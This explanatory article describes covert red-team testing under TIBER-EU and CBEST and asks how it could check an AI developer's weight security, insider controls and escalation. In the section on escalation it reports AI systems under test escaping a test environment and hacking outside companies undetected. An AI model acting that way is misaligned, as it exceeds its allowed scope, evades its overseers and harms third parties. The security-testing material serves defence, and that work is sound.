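# Unannounced adversarial testing of AI developers' internal safety and security controls

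## What a covert test is and what an AI developer has to protect

A covert test is a simulated attack on an organisation whose leaders have agreed to it but whose staff and defenders don't know about it. Financial regulators in the UK and the EU have large banks undergo these tests on their live systems, and the practice in finance now has fixed rules and its own vocabulary. Whether it would also suit companies that build advanced AI models is a newer question. The answer depends partly on what those companies have to protect and partly on what a covert test can measure that cheaper checks cannot.

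In a hypothetical covert test, the night-shift analyst at an AI company sees an alert at 2:40 on a Sunday morning. An engineer's account is copying several hundred gigabytes from the storage area for the company's newest model to a server the analyst does not recognise. The transfer may be harmless, since researchers there move huge files every day. Under the written procedure, the analyst should phone the on-call security manager, but the manager does not pick up. Cutting the connection might ruin a colleague's weekend of work, and leaving a note for the morning shift would be easier. The analyst does not know that hired testers control the account, that the file contains random filler, or that four people in the company are waiting to see whom the analyst reaches and how soon.

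The hired testers are the red team, who play the attacker. The analyst belongs to the blue team, the organisation's own defenders, who do not know that a test is under way. The four who are waiting are the control team, which manages the risks of the test and can stop it. The file of filler is the flag, an agreed target that the red team must reach to show that a real attack would have succeeded.

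Much of this vocabulary comes from TIBER-EU, the testing framework of the European Central Bank (ECB). Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the control team should be as small as possible and usually includes one top executive, such as the security chief. It lets the defenders keep responding to the apparent attack unless their response would do real damage or involve outsiders. If the analyst were about to shut down critical servers or call the police, the control team would pause the test and explain as little as possible. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the EU's detailed rules for these tests, says they are kept secret because security staff who knew of a test would probably be more alert than on a normal working day, which would change the result.

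### How it differs from other checks

An ordinary penetration test searches for technical weaknesses, often in a single system, and the staff who run that system normally know about it. In the invented case, such a test might well have found the hole the red team used, but it would not have revealed that the manager on call does not answer at night. The EU's legal term for a covert test, "threat-led penetration test" (TLPT), is confusing because it contains the name of the ordinary test. A TLPT is conducted covertly on live systems, copies the methods of attackers likely to target that organisation, and covers people and procedures as well as machines.

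An ordinary, announced test is still more thorough than a covert one. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), the US government's handbook on the subject, points out that covert testers do not try every control or look for every weakness. They tend to get in through the most basic flaw they can find and continue from there. They also have to work slowly to avoid detection, which makes the test expensive. Announced tests cost less, carry less risk and are more common. A company that wants a list of weaknesses to fix should probably start with an announced test. Partly because of the cost, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) treats one covert test every three years as the norm.

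A tabletop exercise is a discussion, with no actual attack. *Tabletop Exercise*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people with a role in an emergency plan meeting in a classroom or in small groups, where a facilitator takes them through a scenario with questions. Our analyst would say "I would phone the manager", the manager would agree, and the plan would look sound. But the exercise also lets directors discuss decisions that no one would want to force on them in a live test, such as whether to take a product offline for a week.

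Auditors mostly read policies, system settings and logs and compare them with the rules the company should be following. Scarfone and colleagues call this "examination" and say it finds weaknesses in policy and configuration that testers often miss because they are short of time and avoid techniques that might break things. They recommend combining examination with testing.

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to reward outsiders who find and report flaws within published rules. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has asked researchers under its programme to act in good faith, register accounts with an identifiable address and send reports detailed enough to reproduce the flaw. A company that runs a bounty has consented to testing in general terms, but it does not know who is looking, when, or at what. A bounty has no control team and no flag. Nobody in the organisation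 has agreed to an uninvited test, even in general terms.

A case from October 2026 falls between a bounty and an uninvited test. Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) reports that Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under the bug bounty, and its agents reached pay details, meeting notes and internal chats about advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the Washington Post. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break Anthropic's own software. It said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported anything, that it had cut off access the same day, and that the intruders had not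 touched model weights. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty rules and not disclosing everything it had done in the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

Outsiders can hardly settle that dispute, because the two companies did not agree beforehand on a target or on a shared record of the attack. In a covert test under the EU rules, the red team and the blue team each write a report and then replay the attack together, so the organisation can see which steps its monitoring missed. Anthropic, by contrast, has its own logs and whatever Cathedral chose to tell it.

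The table shows who knows about each kind of check before it starts. The first row follows the EU's rules for banks. The others describe common practice, which varies by company.

| Kind of check | Board | Security chief | Defenders | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert test | Yes; should approve the scope | Usually, as part of the control team | No | No |
| Ordinary penetration test | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Those who run the system |
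| Tabletop exercise | If taking part | Yes | Those taking part | Those taking part |
| Audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Those whom the auditors interview |
| Bug bounty | Of the programme only | Of the programme, not of each attempt | Of the programme, not of each attempt | Can read the public rules |
| Uninvited test | No | No | No | No |

### What there is to test at an AI developer

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers learned in training, which let whoever holds them run the model. A thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for a long time, and it cannot recall the copy. The thief can run the model without the developer's account checks and monitoring, and can train it further to remove its refusals. A covert test of weight security would check whether a red team can reach a planted file stored where the real weights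 are, and whether anyone notices the team on the way. RAND, a US research institute, has a five-level scale for how strong an attacker such defences should withstand.

AI developers also have to protect against insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it or have been tricked or coerced. Insiders are already past most of the defences. Researchers may need to handle weights and training code every day, which makes theft hard to distinguish from normal work. Insiders can also do harm without stealing anything, for instance by altering training data or switching off a log. In the foreword to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide to UK banking regulators' covert testing scheme, Andrew Nye recommends simulating highly privileged internal attackers because firms may have fewer defences inside the network than at its edge.

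That covers what a misused account can do. Finding out whether colleagues would notice, object or give in requires a personnel integrity test, which checks whether staff follow the rules when somebody tempts, presses or deceives them. The banking model helps only partly. Its testers may send deceptive emails or visit under a false pretext, but under the ECB's framework their contracts should rule out blackmail, threats and bribes. A bank can therefore learn from a covert test whether its staff fall for a trick, but much less about whether they would sell their access.

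The last thing to test is the escalation procedure, the rules on who must hear of a warning sign, how fast, and who decides what to do. The analyst's unanswered phone call falls under this procedure. At an AI developer, the company's own models can also cause the emergency. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that AI systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year without being detected (*Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Just over a week before, OpenAI had disclosed that a system under test had found a way out of its test environment and hacked into another technology firm. Nobody could escalate the Anthropic incidents at the time, because escalation starts only when a person or a program notices something. When escalation fails, an attack or a dangerous experiment continues, even if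 the people with the power to stop it would have done so at once.

On 31 August, Anthropic announced changes that include adjustments to containment and monitoring, new rules for third-party testers and the secondment of 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. More people and better monitoring should help, but they leave open how long a warning now takes to get from a screen to someone with the authority to halt a test. An unannounced drill could measure that time.

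A single exercise can test all of this. The hypothetical red team used an insider's account to reach a file placed among the weights, and triggered a warning that staff had to escalate. The test report should still give each result separately, because the red team may get the file even though the analyst did everything right, or fail to get it at a company where nobody would have answered a call about the warning.

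### Where the method comes from

Covert testing on a large scale goes back at least to June 1997, when the US military held the exercise Eligible Receiver 97. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Staff Crisis Action Team (CAT) Activation* (1997), called it a "no-notice interoperability exercise", and most participants had no warning, as Sobczak reported in *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (2015). A red team from the National Security Agency played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces, using only off-the-shelf tools. According to Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, the attack on power grids and emergency phone systems in eight cities was a tabletop game, but the break-in to the computers of US Pacific Command was real. Clay Wilson, who had studied the exercise for the Congressional Research Service, told Sobczak that coordination among the defenders was "very poor". The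 red team seriously degraded military command and control, as Martelle recounts in *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018), and the shock led the Pentagon to set up its first joint cyber command in December 1998, a forerunner of today's US Cyber Command. The Bank of England and other UK regulators have used a similar method to test banks since 2014, under a scheme called CBEST, and the ECB followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) then made such tests compulsory for designated financial firms from 2025. *EU Standards for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025), by the law firm Jones Day, describes the standards for these tests as the first to be harmonised across the whole sector.

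Under the European Commission's rules, the designated firms include banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, clearing houses and securities depositories, the largest trading venues and insurers, and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year. An authority can exempt a firm if its size or risk does not justify a test. Developing AI models is not among the listed activities, so DORA does not require a company to undergo a test merely for developing them. But the ECB writes that organisations of any type or size, in finance or elsewhere, can use the TIBER-EU framework, and it mentions telecommunications and utilities as sectors that a country might wish to add.

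## How TIBER-EU and CBEST run a covert test, from scoping to closure

DORA and the Delegated Regulation set the legal duties of a large bank in the euro area, and most of its deadlines. The TIBER-EU framework, which the Regulation follows closely, explains how to meet those duties in practice but has no legal force of its own. In November 2025 the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* applied the framework to the large banks that the ECB supervises directly under the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), the EU's system of banking supervision. If the framework or the guide conflicts with the law, the law prevails.

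A test has preparation, testing and closure phases. Preparation may take up to six months from the day the bank receives its letter. The attack lasts at least twelve weeks, and closure can take more than four months.

### The letter and the control team

Secrecy begins before the test, when the ECB decides that a bank must take one and asks it to name a single contact. The contact is usually the chief security, risk, technology or information officer, or someone who reports to one of them. This person receives the letter that starts the timetable and later joins the control team.

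The letter names a test manager, an official who follows the test for the authority and checks that the bank keeps to the rules. The test manager may work at the ECB or at a national supervisor or central bank, and always has at least one alternate. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities to pick test managers who are not also supervising the bank, partly to protect secrecy and partly so that the bank treats the test as a chance to learn.

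Within three months of the letter, the bank sends the test manager its first documents: a project plan, the name of the control team's leader, the secure channels and code name for the test, and a statement on whether the testers will be internal or external. Once the authority has accepted these, the bank sets up the rest of the control team, and the authority checks its membership too.

The ECB wants the control team to include trusted people at the top of the bank's chain for reporting security incidents, so that if staff escalate an alarm, it reaches somebody who knows about the test before it reaches anyone outside the bank. At least one member must also be able to find out what the blue team has detected.

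Control team members may also sign non-disclosure agreements. They refer to the bank by a code name that reveals neither its identity nor the nature of the project, and they exchange papers through agreed channels such as encrypted email or an online data room. Only the control team, the bank's management body (roughly, its board), the red team, the threat intelligence provider and the authority may have information about the test. Under the European Commission's rules, the control team needs a strong reason and the test manager's prior agreement before it tells anyone else.

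### Scope, flags and the risk to live systems

The bank has six months from the letter to deliver its scope document, which the board must approve and the authority must then accept. The document lists all the bank's "critical or important functions", meaning those whose failure would seriously damage its finances, interrupt its services or put it in breach of its licence conditions. If the bank leaves one of them out of the test, it has to explain why. The ECB suggests a maximum of ten functions.

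When choosing functions for the scope, the bank considers how much the rest of the financial sector depends on each one and how easily another firm could take it over. The European Commission says the bank should also consider a function's symbolic or political status. The red team will not necessarily attack every function in the scope, because that depends on the scenarios and the route it finds.

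For each computer system behind a chosen function, the control team sets at least one flag concerning the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. At a bank, a flag might be reading customers' files, being able to change a payment, or reaching a point from which an attacker could stop payments. Red teams may enter through any part of the bank's network, including parts that support no critical function, because real attackers would do the same.

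Banks rarely run all these systems themselves, so the ECB recommends that they write permission for such tests into their contracts with technology suppliers. A supplier's employee may sit on the control team, but colleagues who defend the same systems belong to the blue team and must not know about the test. Companies in one group that share systems can run a joint test, and banks that use the same outside supplier can run a pooled one. Every participating bank still makes its own risk assessment.

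That assessment has to be ready before the testing phase, and the control team must revise it if the authority finds it inadequate. The ECB warns that outside testers attacking a bank's live systems may overload a service, crash or damage a system, or lose, change or disclose data. It therefore wants the bank to confirm beforehand that it can restore the systems from backups. The European Commission adds that the blue team, believing that it faces criminals, may cut off a critical service or corrupt data in its hurry to get the intruders out. Somebody may also forget to remove a tool or a back door after the test. The bank remains responsible for all of these risks, even though an authority ordered the test.

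### Who may play the attacker

Before the testing phase begins, the bank hires the red team and a threat intelligence provider, which studies who might attack the bank and how. The European Commission has set minimum requirements for both.

| Requirement | Red team from outside the bank | Threat intelligence provider |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | At least 5 years' experience | At least 5 years' experience |
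| Other staff | At least two people with 2 years each | At least one person with 2 years |
| Earlier assignments, counted across the team | At least 5 | At least 3 |
| References | At least 5 | At least 3 |

Both providers need professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. One company may supply both services, but it has to keep the two groups of staff apart. Conflicts of interest rule out some candidates, such as intelligence staff who are also helping to defend the bank. Before signing a contract, the control team gives the test manager evidence that the providers meet the requirements, and it cannot go ahead if the authority thinks a provider does not meet them. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire people who don't meet every requirement, provided it reduces the extra risk and records how it did so.

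These providers must not destroy equipment without authorisation, make uncontrolled changes to data, deliberately interrupt a critical function, enter systems outside the scope or disclose the results. After the test, they delete the passwords they collected and remove anything they installed.

The large banks that the ECB supervises must always use an outside red team. Other financial firms may use their own employees if the authority agrees, but they must use an outside team for every third test. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's technology company for the past twelve months. The threat intelligence must always come from an outside provider.

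The ECB allows internal red teams only as an exception, and its reasons would apply to any organisation with its own skilled security staff. Internal testers already know what the monitoring can and cannot detect, which an outside attacker would have to find out. They may also be less open about what they did. They must not belong to the group that handles real incidents, and their absence from normal work must not weaken the defences or reveal the test. The ECB recommends putting an experienced outsider in charge alongside them.

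### From intelligence to an attack plan

Collecting intelligence and writing it up usually takes four to six weeks. The provider searches, as an attacker would, for leaked user names and passwords, web addresses that imitate the bank's own, exposed software, revealing posts by employees and information for sale on criminal markets. It also studies which groups are likely to attack the bank, what they want and how they work.

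Banks help with this by giving the provider a description of the systems in scope, their own assessment of the threats and examples of recent attacks. The ECB justifies this help on the grounds that real attackers can spend months preparing and can ignore the law, while the provider has only a few weeks and must obey it. The bank should share only what a capable attacker could have found out with more time and fewer legal or ethical limits. In the ECB's experience, banks that share more benefit more from the test.

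The provider then proposes a range of scenarios, and the leader of the control team picks at least three after hearing from the provider, the red team and the test manager. The set must include an attack on confidentiality, one on integrity and one on availability. Most scenarios must imitate attackers known to threaten the bank. One, which the ECB calls "scenario-X", may instead use a method that experts expect but nobody has yet seen. This option could matter in a field where attack methods change quickly, since a test based only on past attacks would miss the newest ones.

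Once the test manager approves the intelligence report, the red team turns the scenarios into a detailed plan, which normally takes another two or three weeks. The plan sets out how the team expects to get into the network, move through it and get out again, with dates for each stage. It also states which methods are off limits and how far the testers may go in deceiving employees. The testers may try to enter a building or plant a device there, but only with safeguards such as the bank's formal consent. The plan also lists any help the red team may need and when it should receive it. Both the control team and the authority must approve the plan.

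### The active phase and its leg-ups

The red team then has at least twelve weeks. The European Commission based that minimum on experience with earlier TIBER-EU tests, and larger or more complicated banks may need longer. The scenarios can run one after another or at the same time. If one route is closed, the testers should look for another, as a determined attacker would, but they need approval to change the plan itself.

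The testers report to the control team and the test manager at least once a week, and the ECB recommends daily contact, particularly at critical moments. They log everything they do. The blue team can later compare this log with its own records, and it helps the control team distinguish the testers' activity from that of a real intruder in the network at the same time.

Even good testers can get stuck when time is short or the bank is well defended. The control team can then give them a leg-up, which is either information about a system or access to one through a working account or a device inside the network. The plan sets milestones for this with agreed dates, and if the red team misses one, the control team should provide the help promptly. A leg-up outside the plan needs approval from both the control team and the test manager. The ECB rules out leg-ups that would hand the testers the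 flag or switch off a security control.

Without leg-ups, a bank with strong outer defences would pay for a twelve-week test and learn nothing about its inner defences. But if a red team reaches its flag after being given an employee's account, the test shows that the inner defences can fail, not that an outsider would have got that far without help. The red team's report must therefore list every leg-up.

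Leg-ups also threaten secrecy. Somebody has to create the account or issue the laptop, and an unusual request may make a colleague suspicious. The ECB therefore asks the control team to prepare each leg-up in advance, so that the team can deliver it without delay and without raising an alarm.

### When the blue team notices

Detection by the blue team does not end the test. The control team must be told, and then works out with the red team how to continue without revealing that a test is under way. The test manager has to approve their plan. The testers might pause for a while, or abandon the machine that the blue team has found and continue from another.

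The test is most delicate when defenders are about to report the attack outside the bank. In a real attack, they might have a duty to inform a regulator, call the police or warn other banks through an information-sharing service. The ECB asks the control team to agree beforehand on procedures that prevent a simulated attack from triggering these steps, and to contain them if they begin. A senior manager on the control team can take over the decision before anyone outside the bank is contacted.

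This protects the police and other banks from a false alarm, but it also limits what the test can measure. The test can show whether a warning got from the analyst to the top of the bank, but usually not whether the bank would have told the right outsiders in time, because the control team steps in just before that point. An organisation that cares about this final step would have to test it separately or tell the outside body about the test beforehand.

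The framework lets the control team order a temporary or complete halt at any time if it fears damage. For the large banks, the ECB expects the control team to agree on a pause with the test manager. The European Commission lets the control team's leader suspend the test in exceptional circumstances that put data, equipment or critical services at risk at the bank, its suppliers or its business partners. Discovering a real intruder could be such a case.

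If the test can no longer be kept secret, or the attack cannot continue for another reason, the rest of the active phase can become a limited form of purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together. This is a last resort and requires the authority's agreement. The blue team may catch the testers and then let them continue. The two sides may also play out a more complicated crisis as a war game, or try out a particular defence together. This time counts towards the twelve weeks, so a bank does not have to start again because its defenders detected the test.

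Tests also uncover serious weaknesses, and leaving one open for weeks for the sake of the test could be reckless. After consulting the test manager, the control team may have the weakness repaired during the test. Whoever repairs it gets full information about the weakness but as little as possible about how it was found.

The authority treats a leak more severely than a detection. If the control team suspects that the blue team knows of the test, it must tell the test manager at once, and the authority may then refuse to recognise the test. The authority may also refuse if a provider does poor work, somebody has been grossly negligent or there are signs of foul play. The bank normally gets a warning first so that it can fix the problem. If it doesn't fix it, the ECB can end the test and require the bank to repeat it. A bank may choose to finish an unrecognised test for its own benefit, but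 the test won't count towards the bank's legal duty.

### Reports, purple teaming and repairs

Once all sides agree that the attack is over, the control team lead tells the blue team about the test. The red team has four weeks from the end of the active phase to deliver its report. The report covers the flags the team reached or missed, the routes it tried and whether they worked, and the weaknesses it found and their causes.

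The blue team writes its own report, due no later than ten weeks after the active phase ends. For each step of the attack, the team notes what it detected and adds the matching log entries. If the red team copied a file and the blue team has no record of it, either the monitoring failed to register the copying or nobody looked at the monitoring output.

Within the same ten weeks, the two teams meet to replay the attack step by step and discuss what each side did and what the red team could have achieved with more time. They then hold a purple-teaming session to explore what the attack did not cover. They may talk through a different scenario or try a step on the live systems that the testers never reached. The ECB prefers both sessions to take place when the blue team's report is well advanced, because defenders who have already reviewed their logs can ask better questions. It would also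 like the red team's tools to stay in place until both sessions are over, if that is safe.

The test manager now checks that the two reports are complete, with no time limit for doing so. Once the authority tells the bank that they are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary of the whole test and a plan to fix the shortcomings it found. For each shortcoming, the plan must give the cause, the proposed fix, its priority and expected completion date, the people responsible, and the risk of doing nothing. Everyone involved gives feedback on the others' work, although the test manager may decline to.

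These papers would be very useful to a real attacker, so authorities can ask for versions without sensitive details such as machine names and network addresses.

At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test according to the rules. It lists the dates, the functions in scope, any of those functions that were not tested, the length of the active phase and whether the testers were internal. It does not certify that the bank is secure. Its main use is to spare the bank a second test, because authorities in other EU countries can accept it.

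### Why there is no pass mark, and why three years

The ECB states that a test does not end in a pass or a fail. It wants the bank to learn from the test and describes the results as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". A pass mark would also be hard to define. The red team gets help whenever it is stuck, so capturing a flag may reveal little about how the bank would fare against an attacker without help. The team may also miss a flag only because its twelve weeks ran out.

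Incentives probably matter just as much. If a captured flag counted as a failure, the bank would have good reason to propose an easy scope, pick timid testers or hint to its defenders that a test was coming. The bank controls much of the preparation, and an authority could not detect every such move. The bank has less reason to try them when there is no pass mark.

Banks still face pressure over the results, however. The ECB also describes the test as a supervisory tool, and the team that supervises the bank assesses the results and the repair plan and follows up on both. A bank with bad results can expect difficult questions, even if nobody says it failed.

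DORA requires a test at least every three years, and the authority can change the interval for a particular bank. Cost is one reason for the long interval, and the length of the process is another. A bank that uses all the time it is allowed needs well over a year to get from the letter to the repair plan, and the repairs come after that. If tests were annual, the next one would start while the bank was still fixing the problems found in the last.

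### How CBEST differs

CBEST works in much the same way, with a small control group in place of the control team, a code name, separate intelligence and testing firms, an attack on live systems and a plan for repairs. But UK regulators are more involved from the start. In the EU, the bank proposes which functions to test and the authority approves or objects. Under CBEST, according to the Bank of England, the regulator identifies the business services to be tested and writes the first draft of the scope document. A firm can therefore hardly keep its weakest service out of the test if the regulator has chosen it. The firm then proposes the systems behind these services, and the two sides agree on what the attackers should try to do to them.

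The UK regulators also choose which firms to test in a different way. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority regularly agree on a list of firms that suits their supervisory plans. They may also call for a test after a security incident to check that the fixes have worked, and firms can ask for one. A firm that receives the letter has 40 working days to contact its supervisors.

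In CBEST, supervisors take part in the test alongside cyber specialists and use the results to judge how secure the firm is. CBEST has no obvious equivalent to the EU's preference for keeping test managers and supervisors apart. Their involvement gives the regulators better information but may make the firm more guarded. Standard contract clauses entitle the regulator to ask for every draft and final document the providers produce, so a firm would find it hard to soften a report unnoticed. The firm should, however, remove personal data and technical details that the regulator does not need.

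Accreditation is the other large difference. In the EU, each bank checks its own providers against the requirements, and the ECB only recommends using accredited ones where feasible. CBEST firms may hire only companies that the Bank of England has accredited. These companies must also belong to CREST, a professional body for the cyber security industry with an enforceable code of conduct, and employ people who have passed its examinations. CREST has separate certificates for managing threat intelligence, managing simulated attacks and carrying them out. The certified people sign off all major pieces of work. Both providers are independent companies.

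A firm must report a provider to CREST if the provider manipulates the process or the results. The provider, in turn, must report the firm to the regulator if it suspects that the firm has kept a vulnerable system out of the scope, warned its defenders, altered the final report or pressed for a favourable verdict. Organisations outside banking could cheat in a covert test in most of the same ways.

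CBEST's timetable is looser. The Bank of England estimates roughly six weeks for starting up, ten for threat intelligence, fourteen for the penetration test and four for closure. Whole projects take nine to twelve months on average. The Bank warns firms not to treat these figures as a fixed plan, because that could limit the test.

The two frameworks also differ in content. Every CBEST test must at least consider an attack by a malicious insider and one through a supplier. To make such an attack realistic, the Bank of England suggests using real user profiles and devices and, where necessary, letting a few employees or suppliers take part. Physical attacks and attempts to flood a service with traffic may fall outside the test. Testers may instead stop once they reach a position from which they could do the damage.

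The providers also assess the firm's threat intelligence work and its ability to detect and respond to attacks. For the intelligence assessment, staff first score themselves and collect evidence, and the provider then challenges the scores. The providers make these assessments only after the attack is over, because sudden questions about readiness would make staff suspicious.

### A calendar for one invented bank

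Larkfield Bank is an imaginary large bank under the ECB's supervision, and its test is code-named Amber Kettle. The calendar assumes that Larkfield takes all the time each deadline allows, and it uses plausible dates for steps without a deadline.

| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The letter reaches Larkfield's contact | Starts the clock |
| 1 June 2027 | Project plan, code name and other first papers | 3 months from the letter |
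| 1 September 2027 | Scope document with the board's approval | 6 months from the letter |
| 13 September to 22 October 2027 | Threat intelligence and choice of scenarios | None; usually 4 to 6 weeks |
| 25 October to 12 November 2027 | Red team's plan | None; usually 2 to 3 weeks |
| 15 November 2027 to 18 February 2028 | Active phase | At least 12 weeks |
| 17 March 2028 | Red team's report | 4 weeks from the end of the active phase |
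| 28 April 2028 | Blue team's report, replay and purple teaming all complete | 10 weeks from the end of the active phase |
| 26 May 2028 | Authority confirms that both reports are complete | None |
| 21 July 2028 | Summary report and repair plan | 8 weeks from that confirmation |
| September 2028 | Attestation | None |

Larkfield's contact is its security chief, who goes on to lead a control team of five. Over the summer the team hires the two providers and chooses four critical functions. One of the flags is the ability to release a payment without the usual second approval. The active phase runs for fourteen weeks because the control team wants no risky steps while the bank closes its books for the year.

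By 10 December the red team has tried for four weeks to get in from outside and failed. The plan allows for this, and on 13 December the control team gives it a laptop and an ordinary employee's account. On 18 January an analyst notices the account searching a payment server and disconnects the laptop. Her manager wants to alert the national cyber-response team. The request goes up to the security chief, who takes charge of the case and does not alert the team. With the test manager's approval, the laptop stays disconnected, as it would in a real attack, and the red team continues from a second account kept in reserve under the plan.

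On 9 February the testers show that they could release a payment, but they don't release one. Their report records a captured flag and two leg-ups. The blue team's report records the detection on 18 January but doesn't mention the second account, which was active for three weeks. In the purple teaming session, the two teams learn that the payment server was sending its logs to a system that nobody checked. The repair plan gives the head of monitoring until November 2028 to fix that. If the ECB counts three years from one letter to the next, it will write to Larkfield again in March 2030.

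## What covert tests find and what a warning hides

Reports on individual tests stay confidential, so the public learns about covert tests in finance mainly from annual reviews in which UK regulators summarise CBEST results without naming firms. The latest review, from the Bank of England (2025) and its fellow regulators, covers 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and companies that run financial infrastructure.

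### The same weaknesses in three UK reviews

The red teams in those assessments succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per assessment. A tactic is one step of an attack, such as getting a password or moving from one machine to the next. The number is hard to interpret because the regulators don't say how many steps failed, how many the defenders noticed, or at how many firms the testers reached a flag.

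Few of the published findings involve clever techniques. Some firms had weak passwords or did not enforce their own password rules, and employees kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Some accounts used by administrators and by programs had more access than they needed, which helped the testers use one stolen account to take control of others. This was easier still on networks without internal barriers, such as those with little separation between development and live systems.

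The tests also found that badly tuned monitoring missed the early stages of attacks and data leaving the firm. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was asking for help. Criminals exploit this weakness too. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cites Scattered Spider, a group that has talked helpdesk staff into resetting passwords and login codes. Employees also fell for deceptive emails, and job descriptions and social media posts gave the testers useful details.

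Much of this was already in the Bank of England's review for 2023 and in the Bank of England's review for 2024.

| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Poor checks on quality; passwords in accessible internal stores | Weak passwords; storage in plain text | Weak passwords; storage in spreadsheets and open folders |
| Second login step | Missing for some critical systems | Missing for some administrators and critical systems | Recommended, but not among the listed weaknesses |
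| Access rights | Wider than necessary | Wider than necessary; shared administrator accounts | Wider than necessary |
| Detection | Missing logs, or logs kept too briefly | Badly tuned monitoring; failure to notice data theft | Badly tuned monitoring; failure to notice data theft |
| Response | Too few specialists; incident records open to too many people | Failure to contain testers after detecting them | No separate finding on containment |
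| Helpdesks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Little or no checking of identity |
| Staff | Too much technical detail in public | Deceptive emails; too much detail in public | Deceptive emails; too much detail in public |

The 2023 review also lists things that went well. At some firms, security staff removed the testers before they could affect an important service, employees promptly reported the deceptive emails, and passwords withstood attempts to crack them. The two later reviews focus on weaknesses, so they may make the test results look worse than they were.

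The recurring findings don't prove that firms ignore their results, because the group of firms changes from year to year. But the regulators publish the reviews so that other firms can learn from them, and some firms still don't seem to have learned the lesson about passwords. The regulators say problems recur because firms often make quick repairs without fixing the underlying cause, such as an incomplete list of their equipment.

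Firms judged themselves more favorably, and in 2025 they scored their own threat intelligence work above target in every category. They rated day-to-day intelligence operations as their strongest area, although these had been among the weakest in both earlier reviews. The scores could reflect better work or more generous scoring, a doubt that applies less to the results of an outside attack.

An announced test or an audit could probably have uncovered about half of these findings, such as the weak passwords and excessive access rights. But people who expect a test can do better for a few weeks at helpdesk checks, handling deceptive emails and responding to alarms. The case for covert testing therefore depends mostly on findings about how people react.

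### Five months inside a US federal agency

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) has published a much fuller account of a single test. The target was a large federal civilian organisation that CISA does not name. Under a programme called SILENTSHIELD, a red team spent about five months in 2023 imitating a foreign state's hackers without telling the defenders. A few "trusted agents" in the organisation, equivalent to a control team, knew about the test. The red team then worked openly with the defenders for another three months.

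The team first got in through a web server with a known flaw that the organisation had not fixed. It told the trusted agents about the flaw promptly, but the organisation took more than two weeks to install the available fix and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly. From the web server, the testers took over one part of the network but could not reach the main office systems. They got into those by sending an employee a deceptive email. On a shared drive they found a password file left by a former employee. Two of the accounts in it had extensive privileges on the network and had kept the same passwords for more than eight years. The testers eventually controlled the whole office network, including its most sensitive systems, and crossed from it into another federal organisation.

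CISA writes that the defenders never detected the team during this first phase, although they had warnings. Security software recognised and isolated several of the testers' tools, including the one in the original email, but the analysts' daily routine did not always include reading those alerts. A faulty tool sent eight gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and the monitoring did not flag it as unusual. System administrators noticed strange activity on the first part of the network and investigated it for weeks without the security operations centre knowing. The testers could see the administrators searching, so they moved their tools and carried on.

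The organisation's forensics team wrote a report on the first break-in, but it covered only the vulnerable servers and left out the administrators' inquiry. "Undetected" therefore means that nobody had connected the evidence. The organisation needed someone to read the alerts and a working escalation procedure between two groups of its staff, and better monitoring software would not have provided either. An announced test could easily have missed both problems.

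Five months is a minimum, because the security operations centre learned of the test from CISA rather than discovering it. By then the testers had reached their first goals and had begun to imitate a wider range of attackers, many of them less skilled, to attract attention.

The defenders were also used to tests by the organisation's internal red team. They regularly caught it and had tuned their detection to its habits. A new attacker using different methods got past nearly all of that detection. A company can become good at detecting its own testers and mistake this for good security. The Bank of England urges firms to change providers between CBEST tests, partly to bring in different techniques.

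CISA did not also attack the organisation after a warning, however, so its account of SILENTSHIELD cannot show how much better the defenders would have done with notice. Measuring that difference requires cases in which the amount of notice varied, and the best documented ones come from outside cyber security.

### Guards who had seen the attacks

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium for the US Department of Energy (DOE). On 26 June 2003, its guards defended it against four mock attacks. Live exercises cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so the plant simulates most attacks on a computer and runs a few live to check the results. The computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four. They won all four, which made the site manager suspicious.

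According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two of the participating guards had watched computer simulations of all four attacks the day before. They did not learn the order of the attacks, but inspectors who watched the same simulations saw that certain events would reveal which attack had begun. After the first attack, word of the order of the remaining ones also spread among the lower ranks. The two guards denied that what they had seen affected their decisions. The inspectors concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

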